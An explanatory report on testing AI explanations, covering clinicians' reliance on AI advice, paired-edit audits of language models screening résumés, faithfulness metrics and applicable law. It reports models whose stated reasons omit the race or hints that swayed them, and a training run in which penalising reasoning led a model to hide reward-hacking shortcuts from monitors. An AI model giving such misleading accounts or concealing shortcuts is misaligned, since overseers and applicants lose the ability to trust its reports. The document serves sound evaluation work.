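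A further experiment could test whether the format of the explanation or the doctors' unfamiliarity was the problem. It would show the same biased model to radiologists and ward doctors, giving some in each profession a heat map and the others one written sentence about what the model relied on. If the sentence helped both professions, the format was at fault. If the heat map helped only the radiologists, the cause was probably unfamiliarity.

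### Appropriate reliance

Clinicians rely on AI appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. These are separate skills, since a clinician who always follows the model accepts all of its correct advice but never catches an error.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure both skills with a method developed by Schemmer and others. The doctor answers first, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The two rates are

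$$\text{Acceptance}=\frac{\text{cases where the doctor switches to the model's right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was wrong and the model right}}$$

$$\text{Rejection}=\frac{\text{cases where the doctor keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was right and the model wrong}}$$

The paper calls the two measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Neither counts cases where the doctor and the model were both right or both wrong.

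Average accuracy can rise while the rejection rate falls. Suppose doctors judging 1,000 cases on their own get 700 right. The table shows how many they get right after seeing the model's advice, with and without an explanation.

| Before the advice | Cases | Right after advice alone | Right after advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model both right | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Doctor wrong, model right | 250 | 125 (50% accepted) | 175 (70% accepted) |
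| Doctor right, model wrong | 100 | 80 (80% rejected) | 50 (50% rejected) |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **805** | **825** |

The explanation raises accuracy from 80.5% to 82.5%, but it also makes doctors abandon a correct answer in 50 cases instead of 20. This doesn't show up in the average because the model corrects doctors more often than it misleads them.

Now suppose the hospital starts treating a group of patients for whom the model is biased. The doctors still get 700 cases right on their own, but the model is right and the doctor wrong in only 150 cases. In another 150, the doctor is right and the model wrong, and in 550 both are right. With the same acceptance and rejection rates, doctors get 745 cases right with the advice alone and 730 with the explanation. An explanation that passed a test of average accuracy would therefore lead doctors to get 15 fewer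 cases right in the group where the hospital most needs protection from the model's errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied how people use AI advice and found that adding written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But this score combined cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

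### The comparisons a test needs

The JAMA study included cases where the model was known to be wrong, cases without AI, and a group that saw predictions without explanations. Its results show what a tester would have concluded if any of these had been missing. The figures are the study's results added to the 73% baseline and rounded.

| Missing part | Comparison that remains | What the tester would conclude |
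|---|---|---|
| Cases where the model is wrong | 76% without heat maps, 77% with them | Heat maps make a useful model slightly better |
| Cases without AI | 62% without heat maps, 64% with them | Heat maps may help a little, with no sign that clinicians would do better with no AI |
| Predictions without heat maps | 73% with no AI, 64% with a biased model and heat maps | Something did harm, but it could have been either the model or the heat maps |

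The group without explanations also helps separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the model's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% after a saliency map was added. The map accounted for less than one point of the six-point gain, which can only be calculated with the prediction-only figure.

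The baseline cases have to come from a workflow that doesn't use AI at all. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied 259 clinicians treating the same condition as in the JAMA study. On judgements where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time with no AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. The study also tested hiding the wrong predictions behind a message that the model "defers to you". Clinicians then chose the right treatment 55% of the time and failed to give 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% with no AI. A hospital that used the cases with hidden predictions as its baseline would have measured a 5-point drop in accuracy from wrong advice, instead of 12 points.

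Both Michigan studies also put the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the apparent effect of AI. This doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because both groups saw the cases in the same order. Testers can avoid the problem by randomizing where the cases without AI appear.

Adding a group with false explanations can show whether doctors respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers created false explanations for ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions, and did not tell the doctors. If doctors follow dose recommendations as willingly with false explanations as with real ones, the real explanations aren't helping them judge the advice.

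### Written explanations for radiologists

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which might be easier to interpret than heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from scans and a short description, answering in free text. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which included the model's mistakes.

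| Output | Radiologists | Accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 30 | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. The remaining 24 radiologists had no AI.

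Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Some of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They note that this check drops the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference.

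Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with the diagnosis alone (25–31%). The 30% figure also comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 was right in the other 16. The trial is therefore good evidence that written reasoning can improve diagnosis, but only weak evidence that it helps doctors reject wrong advice.

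These rates also include radiologists who would have made the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the model's answer. To estimate how often that happens, a tester can count how often the group without AI makes the same mistakes on the same cases.

### When citations make a wrong answer convincing

Chanda and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They accepted 64.3% of the correct advice that could have helped them and rejected 64.6% of the wrong advice that could have misled them.

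The two rates moved in opposite directions when a source seemed to support the answer.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians seem to have treated a supportive source as a reason to trust the answer, and usually they were right to. When the answer was wrong, the same habit seems to have led them to abandon a correct diagnosis in 15 of 23 cases. The study doesn't prove that the citations caused this, because no group saw the answers without them. Wrong answers plausible enough to fool a dermatologist may also be easy to find supportive sources for. Adding a group that saw no citations would show how much the citations helped persuade physicians.

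Professional knowledge may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation, including ones from language models, on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw these explanations, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice. Both groups did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making up their own minds.

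Because of that last result, a test that asks for the doctor's answer first could overestimate how often doctors will reject the model's errors in practice. Measuring acceptance and rejection rates requires that order, but hospital software may show the prediction as soon as the scan opens. A hospital should either have doctors answer first on the wards too or run a second test that shows the prediction first and compares doctors' accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong with that of doctors who have no AI.

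### Treatments that are neither right nor wrong

Many treatment decisions involve more than accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose from a grid of options that combined fluids with drugs to raise blood pressure. Five experts had scored every option in advance. One randomly placed case came without AI advice. In the others, each physician saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three to avoid.

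| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone, although their lead over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment next to it on the grid, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Counting only rejections would not have distinguished good adjustments from bad ones, so for treatments it is better to score the final decision.

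The study did not test explanations, but its results set a demanding baseline that explanations would have to beat. The physicians improved on weak advice without being given any rationale, and a few wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

### Finding enough wrong advice to test

An ordinary sample contains few cases that test whether doctors can resist a model's mistake. Of the 736 decisions in the dermatology study, only 48 began with the physician right and the assistant wrong. A tester would need about 370 such decisions with the explanation and 370 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55% in the rate at which doctors reject wrong advice. If such cases were as rare as in the dermatology study, each group would need roughly 5,700 decisions in total. It would need more if each doctor made many of them, because one person's decisions tend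 to be alike.

The tester should therefore select cases where the model is wrong. Some should be the model's own errors, which may also be hard for doctors. Others should come from a planted bias like the ones in the JAMA study, which can produce errors that a doctor ought to catch. Too many errors in a row would make doctors suspicious of advice they might trust in practice. The mammogram experiment dealt with this by making the first ten suggestions correct, then mixing 12 wrong ones into the next 40. The tester can weight the cases to match how often the model errs in the hospital when computing average accuracy, but the rejection rate should be reported separately, with its own pass mark.

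## Hiring: whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Some employers have a language model read each résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant. The model can also write its reasons, such as a lack of recent experience with cloud software. A recruiter can check that the résumé lacks this experience, but not whether the model would have recommended the applicant if the résumé had included it. To find out, the tester has to edit the résumé's text and run the model again, just as a tester of a credit model replaces numerical features.

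### The paired-edit test

1. Choose an attribute, such as the race that a name suggests.
2. Make two versions of a résumé that differ only in that attribute.
3. Run the model on both with the same prompt, and record its decisions and stated reasons.
4. If the decisions differ, check whether either set of reasons mentions the attribute.

The first three steps are older than language models. In an experiment from the early 2000s, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some under distinctively Black names and others under distinctively White ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the method to language models, using 24,024 Black–White pairs for 6,006 job postings.

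A name can also suggest age or social class, so a result from one pair of names may have little to do with race. Using many names reduces this risk. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

The tester also has to decide what "differ only in that attribute" means. *LIBERTy* (2026), a set of artificial test cases, includes job applicants whose gender affects their rating only through their education and work experience. Swapping names would miss such indirect effects. A discrimination audit should test for them, but they matter less when testing stated reasons. If a model rejects a woman because of a career break and its explanation cites the break, the stated reason is the real one, even if more women than men take career breaks.

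### The rate of unmentioned influence

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a decision about a borderline applicant can change when the tester runs the same résumé twice. The comparator should therefore be a swap between two names that suggest the same race and sex. Suppose a tester makes both kinds of swap on 1,000 résumés:

| | Swap that changes race | Swap within the same race |
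|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 90 | 40 |
| Decision changed and neither set of reasons mentions race | 81 | 39 |

Let F be the number of changed decisions, U the number of those with no mention of race, and F₀ and U₀ the same counts for the swap within a race. The rate of unmentioned influence is

$$\text{Rate}=\frac{U-U_0}{F-F_0}=\frac{81-39}{90-40}=84\%$$

Race therefore accounts for about 50 of the changed decisions, and in about 42 of those the model's reasons leave it out. Without the comparator, the tester would have reported 81/90, or 90%, and attributed 40 chance changes to race. The calculation assumes that chance changes are equally common under both swaps. It becomes unreliable when F is close to F₀, because a small error in either count then changes the result a lot.

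The tester should first check that the attribute has an effect at all. McNemar's test compares b, the number of pairs in which only the Black-named version gets an interview, with c, the number in which only the White-named version does:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the 90 changes split 70 to 20, the result is 50²/90 = 27.8. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With a 45 to 45 split, the result is zero, even though the decision changed more than twice as often as it did for names of the same race. This could happen if a model favoured Black applicants for some jobs and White applicants for others. McNemar's test would miss this problem, but comparing the total number of changes with the comparator would reveal it.

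### Neutral reasons for biased decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made paired versions of 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing names and pronouns to signal race and sex. They asked several models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

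With a simple prompt, these instructions worked, and the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding an employer's name, its locations and text from its careers page. When the employer was Meta and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumé. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

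The largest gap in the study was about 12 points. Every bias that appeared favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, and removing the language about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. It does not matter for a test of stated reasons which group gains, because a White applicant rejected because of race and a Black applicant accepted because of race would both get a false explanation.

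Karvonen and Marks checked the models' explanations with a keyword search and a GPT-4o review, and found no mention of race or sex in any setting where the decisions were biased. They then examined a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that writes out extended reasoning before it answers. In one setting, it recommended Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés depended on the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never acknowledged this for any of them.

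Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but random changes would not consistently favour one group, so they are unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points. Although none of the 63 explanations contained a mention, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Even so, a recruiter reading the explanations would have had almost no warning.

The paper prints one pair of responses in full. The model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, which listed an engineering degree and about 20 years of mostly military experience. Both responses included the same three concerns: the military background, the résumé's format and a lack of modern technology. The response for Williams described the skills as transferable, while the one for Baker included the conclusion that the concerns might keep him out of the top tier. Each concern had some basis in the résumé, but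 none can explain the different outcomes, because all three appeared in both responses. The responses differed in how much the concerns counted, which someone who saw only Baker's rejection could not have noticed.

Hiding names would not have solved the problem. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, open models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using a separate set of examples. This is good evidence that race played a part. An employer can repeat the check only on a model whose internal workings it can access.

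### Searching for influences nobody suspected

Swapping applicants' names will not reveal that a model prefers applicants who write formally. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to read a sample of applications, propose attributes that might matter and write the edits to test them. The researchers tested seven models this way on three tasks, including hiring, for which they had 1,336 résumés. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the model cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

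Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring without mentioning it, and five did the same for applicants with Black-sounding names. These effects were about 3 to 5 points. The search also found preferences that a test of names would have missed. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description did not mention languages. On loan applications, two models favoured formal writing by 3.3 and 4.4 points without mentioning it.

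Some of these findings may be false positives. A third of the biases flagged across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The edits may also have changed more than intended, although an automated check had discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for poor edits. Like Karvonen and Marks, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, so they would miss an influence that helped each group equally often.

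Their definition of a mention leaves another gap because it includes cases where a model brings up an attribute only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, for example describing demographic details on loan applications as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could therefore name race, deny using it, be swayed by it anyway and still pass. Because a false denial is worse than an omission, testers should separately count explanations that cite the attribute as a reason, dismiss it or leave it out.

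### Comparing every influence with every stated reason

A paired edit can also check the reasons a model gives. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which was better qualified 100 times, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality but never sex. The researchers then swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else. If the explanations had been right, the 26-year-old would have stayed ahead. Instead, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and one explanation cited her greater experience as an advantage.

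Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score covering every concept in a question, such as the applicants' ages or skills. They measure two things for each concept C:

- **Its effect.** They change or remove the concept and measure how far the model's spread of answers shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the spread stays the same.
- **How often the model cites it.** This is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer.

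The faithfulness score for a question x is the correlation between the two across all its concepts:

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\mathrm{Corr}_{C}\bigl(\text{effect of }C,\ \text{citation rate of }C\bigr)$$

A score near 1 means that the model mostly cites the concepts that matter most. The researchers tested three models on 30 questions about pairs of people, written to invite stereotypes, and collected 50 answers to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The paper describes GPT-3.5 as the most faithful, but the order could easily be wrong because the intervals around these scores overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). On 30 medical exam questions, all three scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

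An explanation can score well despite a serious omission. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
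| How rich each man was | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| **Faithfulness score** | **0.72** | | **−0.34** | |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, although wealth had three quarters as much effect as the men's actions and the explanations rarely cited it. An employer should therefore check the results for each concept as well as the overall score, especially for concepts the law forbids it to consider.

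GPT-4o's low score has a less worrying explanation. It nearly always answered that the question was ambiguous instead of choosing between the men, but when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help. The mention of wealth seems to have triggered training that discourages stereotyping. The stated reason was still incomplete, but an unmentioned influence can evidently be a safeguard, so someone has to judge each one before deciding how to respond.

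The method also catches reasons that sound relevant but have no effect. An applicant who reads that she was rejected for lacking cloud experience might pay for a course. The employer can test that reason by adding the experience to her résumé and checking whether the model then recommends an interview.

### Tests on reasoning models

Tests of this kind for language models go back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. Turpin and colleagues also devised the type of question about pairs of people that Matton and colleagues used.

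Newer "reasoning models" write a long working draft before they answer, but the draft can leave out something that changed the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

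Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. When the hint influenced their answers, models acknowledged it at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the working drafts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Recruiters and applicants will usually see only the final answer. An employer should therefore score it separately, because a good result for the draft does not show that the explanation in a rejection letter is complete.

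The definition of an acknowledgement matters too. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three automated methods scored the same 10,276 influenced answers.

| Method | All hints | Hints that suggest an answer to please someone |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of language models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| A stricter language model | 69.7% | 53.9% |

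The strict method counted a mention only if the hint served as a reason for the answer, while the keyword search counted any explicit reference to the hint. A model that wrote "the professor suggested B" and then argued for B on other grounds could pass the keyword search and fail the strict method. The choice of method can also change which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel and seventh under the strict method. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies define a mention in the same way.

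Results from exam hints are also a poor guide to hiring. A hint is conspicuous and points to one answer, while a name is a small detail in a long document, and models may have learned in training not to discuss its racial associations. Claude 4 Sonnet's zero mentions in 63 résumés suggest that mention rates could be much lower in hiring than on exams. Newer models have replaced most of those in the hiring studies, so employers have to test the model they plan to use with their own prompt.

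### Penalising what the model writes

An employer that finds race in a model's reasoning and trains the model to leave it out may not get the result it wants. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of this from a small training run, separate from its products, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

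During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, the combined figures show that every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the behaviour got worse.

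No one has shown the same effect for race in hiring, but the risk is similar. Penalising any mention of race rewards a model for omitting race from its explanation, whether or not race affects its decision. An instruction such as "give only job-related reasons" could also remove race from the explanations without changing the decisions. An employer that changes its prompt or model in this way should repeat the paired edits and check that both the number of changed decisions and the number of mentions of race have fallen.

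### Whether a small influence counts as a reason

A defender of these models could object that an explanation has to leave something out, and that an effect of 3 to 5 points is too small to include. Lenders list only the principal factors in a credit denial.

The average of 4 points comes from a few decisions that race reversed, not from a slight effect on every decision. In the illustrative test of 1,000 résumés, race changed whether the applicant got an interview in about 50 cases and made no difference in the other 950 or so. Leaving race out of the explanation is reasonable for the 950 but misleading for the 50.

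The objection is stronger for borderline applicants. If a résumé is close enough to the cut-off, almost any edit might reverse the decision, even a change of font, which no one would call the real reason. The swap between names of the same race partly accounts for this, because it shows how often an unimportant edit changes the result.

A tester can also compare the attribute's effect with the effects of the reasons the model gave. For Todd Baker, the tester would tidy up the format of his résumé, add modern technical skills, and see how often each edit gets him an interview. If changing the name works as often as fixing a stated concern, the name is too important to leave out of the explanation. If the stated concerns matter far more, the explanation has at least named the main reasons. Karvonen and Marks did not run this comparison, so their results show that the explanations were incomplete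 but not that the stated concerns were unimportant.

The size of an effect is also the wrong standard for some attributes. An employer may reasonably ignore a small preference for formal writing, but discrimination law has no exemption for small effects of race. Small effects can also change many outcomes. If a large employer screens 100,000 applicants a year, an effect of 4 points would change the result for thousands.

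### What written reasoning is still good for

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's stated reasoning may help people monitor it, even if the reasoning does not fully match the model's internal workings, as long as it reveals problems often enough. In the illustrative test, the model mentioned race in about 8 of the 50 decisions that race had changed. Those mentions could alert an employer to the problem, even though the other 42 or so explanations were misleading.

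An employer should therefore investigate if a model cites an applicant's race as a reason, but learns little if the model never does. Karvonen and Marks found no such mentions, so monitoring the model's stated reasons would have missed all the bias in their setting.

Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones probably depends on the task. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model cannot solve a hard enough problem without writing out the steps, so the text has to contain much of what produced the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening résumés is different, because a model can easily justify either decision afterwards. Their explanation is plausible and would account for why a model's reasoning about a difficult calculation is more informative than its reasoning about whether to interview someone.

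A monitor can look for patterns across thousands of explanations, but an applicant receives only one and needs to know whether it is true. The research so far gives applicants little reason to rely on a model's explanation unless the employer has tested the reasons the model gives.

### What applicants are owed

Applicants in the EU have the clearest right to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, can ask the organisation that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision with the system's help, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The data protection rules behind the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling cover only fully automated decisions.

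When the right begins is open to argument. Lawmakers adopted amendments to the Act on 8 July 2026, with effect from 27 July, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The amendments kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain obligations and categories of system, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August. But an employer could reply that a recruitment system does not legally count as high-risk until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Employers would be wise to prepare for requests now rather than wait for a court or regulator to settle the question.

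New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before using it, and to publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance, and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The law does not require the employer to explain why it rejected a particular person, or to show that any explanation it gives is accurate.

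The audit might not detect the biases that paired edits reveal. It compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or gives them high scores. Suppose that without names, a model would select 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, and that including Black-sounding names raises the rate for Black applicants by 5 percentage points. The model then selects 50% of each group, and the audit finds no difference, although names decided the outcome for one Black applicant in 20.

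No general federal law in the United States requires employers, unlike lenders, to give reasons for rejecting someone. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants are seeking access to hiring scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets people see and correct their credit records. They argue that Eightfold, which rates applicants for employers, produces consumer reports as the Act defines them. If the courts agree, applicants could request the report on them and dispute mistakes in it, but they still could not tell from a score whether their name had affected it.

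## Checking the tests on data where the right explanation is known

A faithfulness score can be wrong. If one explanation tool scores 0.8 and another 0.6, the first may be more faithful, or the scoring method may favour it for an unrelated reason. A tester can find out which by scoring explanations in cases where the right explanation is already known.

### How removing features distorts a score

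Replacing the features that an explanation names can create a case unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's output for it unreliable. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example from models that classify molecules. When researchers kept only the part of a toxic molecule that the explanation named, the model represented the fragment more like a non-toxic molecule. The explanation may have named the wrong part, or the model may have failed to recognise the right part on its own, and the score is not enough to tell which.

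Deletion and insertion are two common scores for heat maps. The deletion score replaces the most important pixels first and tracks how quickly the model's confidence falls. The insertion score starts with a blank image, restores the most important pixels first and tracks how quickly confidence rises. The problem with both is that the tester has to choose what replaces the missing pixels, such as black, an average colour or random noise.

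The choice of replacement can decide which method wins a deletion test. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a network that recognises objects in photographs, and found that the deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement. It also proves that rankings can change even when the model is just a weighted sum. Suppose a score is A + 3B, with A = 5 and B = 1. Setting A to zero changes the score by 5, and setting B to zero changes it by 3, so A looks more important. If we instead add a random amount between 0 and 1 to each feature in turn, the score changes by 0.5 on average for A and 1.5 for B, so B looks more important.

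The insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike real photographs. No commonly used replacement both removed the information and kept the image realistic. With most of them, the network confidently named an object even when the replacement filled the whole image.

A lender can better justify its choice because it replaces an applicant's values with those of the reference applicant. But the resulting hybrids can still be impossible, such as a person whose only account is 20 years old but whose average account age is eight months. Picard and colleagues measure how unusual an altered image is by its distance from the nearest real image, as the network represents them. A lender could do the same with applicants and report faithfulness separately for realistic and unrealistic hybrids.

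Another remedy is to remove the named features from the training data too and train a new model, so that it is used to incomplete records. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that the new model is no longer the one in use. *F-Fidelity* (2024) adds that the pattern of gaps may reveal the answer to the retrained model, so it instead fine-tunes the existing model on cases with random parts hidden. A lender could go further and hide random features while training the model it will use for decisions, if accuracy doesn't suffer.

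### Hundreds of metrics and little agreement

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 sources and sorted the more than 400 explanation metrics they found into 41 groups. The metrics in 18 of these groups directly measure faithfulness, but the researchers found no universally accepted way to measure it. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score.

The metrics often disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and others in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method that one metric ranked highest often came last on another. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because different formulas test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues proved. But some metrics also depended strongly on settings whose influence their inventors had not documented.

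To judge an explanation method's absolute quality, a tester needs to know the correct attributions. Adding more metrics will not show which metrics are right. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small tests like those programmers use to check parts of a program, points out that most metrics only roughly compare one method with others.

### A rule that uses two of five features

Suppose a tester invents applicants with five features: missed payments, utilisation, inquiries, income and length of credit history. The tester also writes the scoring rule:

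$$\text{risk}=2\times\text{missed payments}+0.05\times\text{utilisation (\%)}$$

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 5. The rule doesn't use the other three features, so an explanation tool that lists any of them as a reason for a decision is wrong.

An applicant with two missed payments and 60% utilisation scores 4 + 3 = 7 and is refused. The reference applicant, with no missed payments and 20% utilisation, scores 1. The table shows the comprehensiveness of four possible answers, which is how much the risk falls when both features named in the answer are set to their reference values.

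| Features named | Correct reasons | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and utilisation | 2 | 6 |
| Missed payments and inquiries | 1 | 4 |
| Utilisation and income | 1 | 2 |
| Inquiries and income | 0 | 0 |

Of the ten possible pairs of reasons, one is entirely right, six are half right and three are entirely wrong, so a tool that guessed at random would name both reasons correctly 10% of the time. The test should use only applicants who are worse than the reference on both features. An applicant with 20% utilisation has only one true reason, so a tool that must give two would get the second one wrong.

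The table can also be used to check the metric. Comprehensiveness passes here because it gives the correct pair the highest score and the entirely wrong pair the lowest. But suppose the tester trains a model on the rule's decisions, and the model matches the rule for every realistic applicant. If replacing inquiries and income creates a very unrealistic record, the model's score might fall by 7, and the wrong pair would score higher than the correct one. A tester who didn't know the rule would probably blame the tool that named the correct pair.

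A trained model may also learn something different from the rule. If people with many missed payments tend to have many inquiries, the model may use inquiries as a substitute, and a tool that names inquiries would be right. Before marking the tool wrong, the tester has to vary the number of inquiries across realistic records and confirm that the model's score stays the same.

### The synthetic ground-truth framework

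For this reason, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the right explanation by what the trained model does. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial pictures in which the combination of beak, wings, tail and other parts determines a bird's class. The importance of part j is the fall in the model's score when the part is removed:

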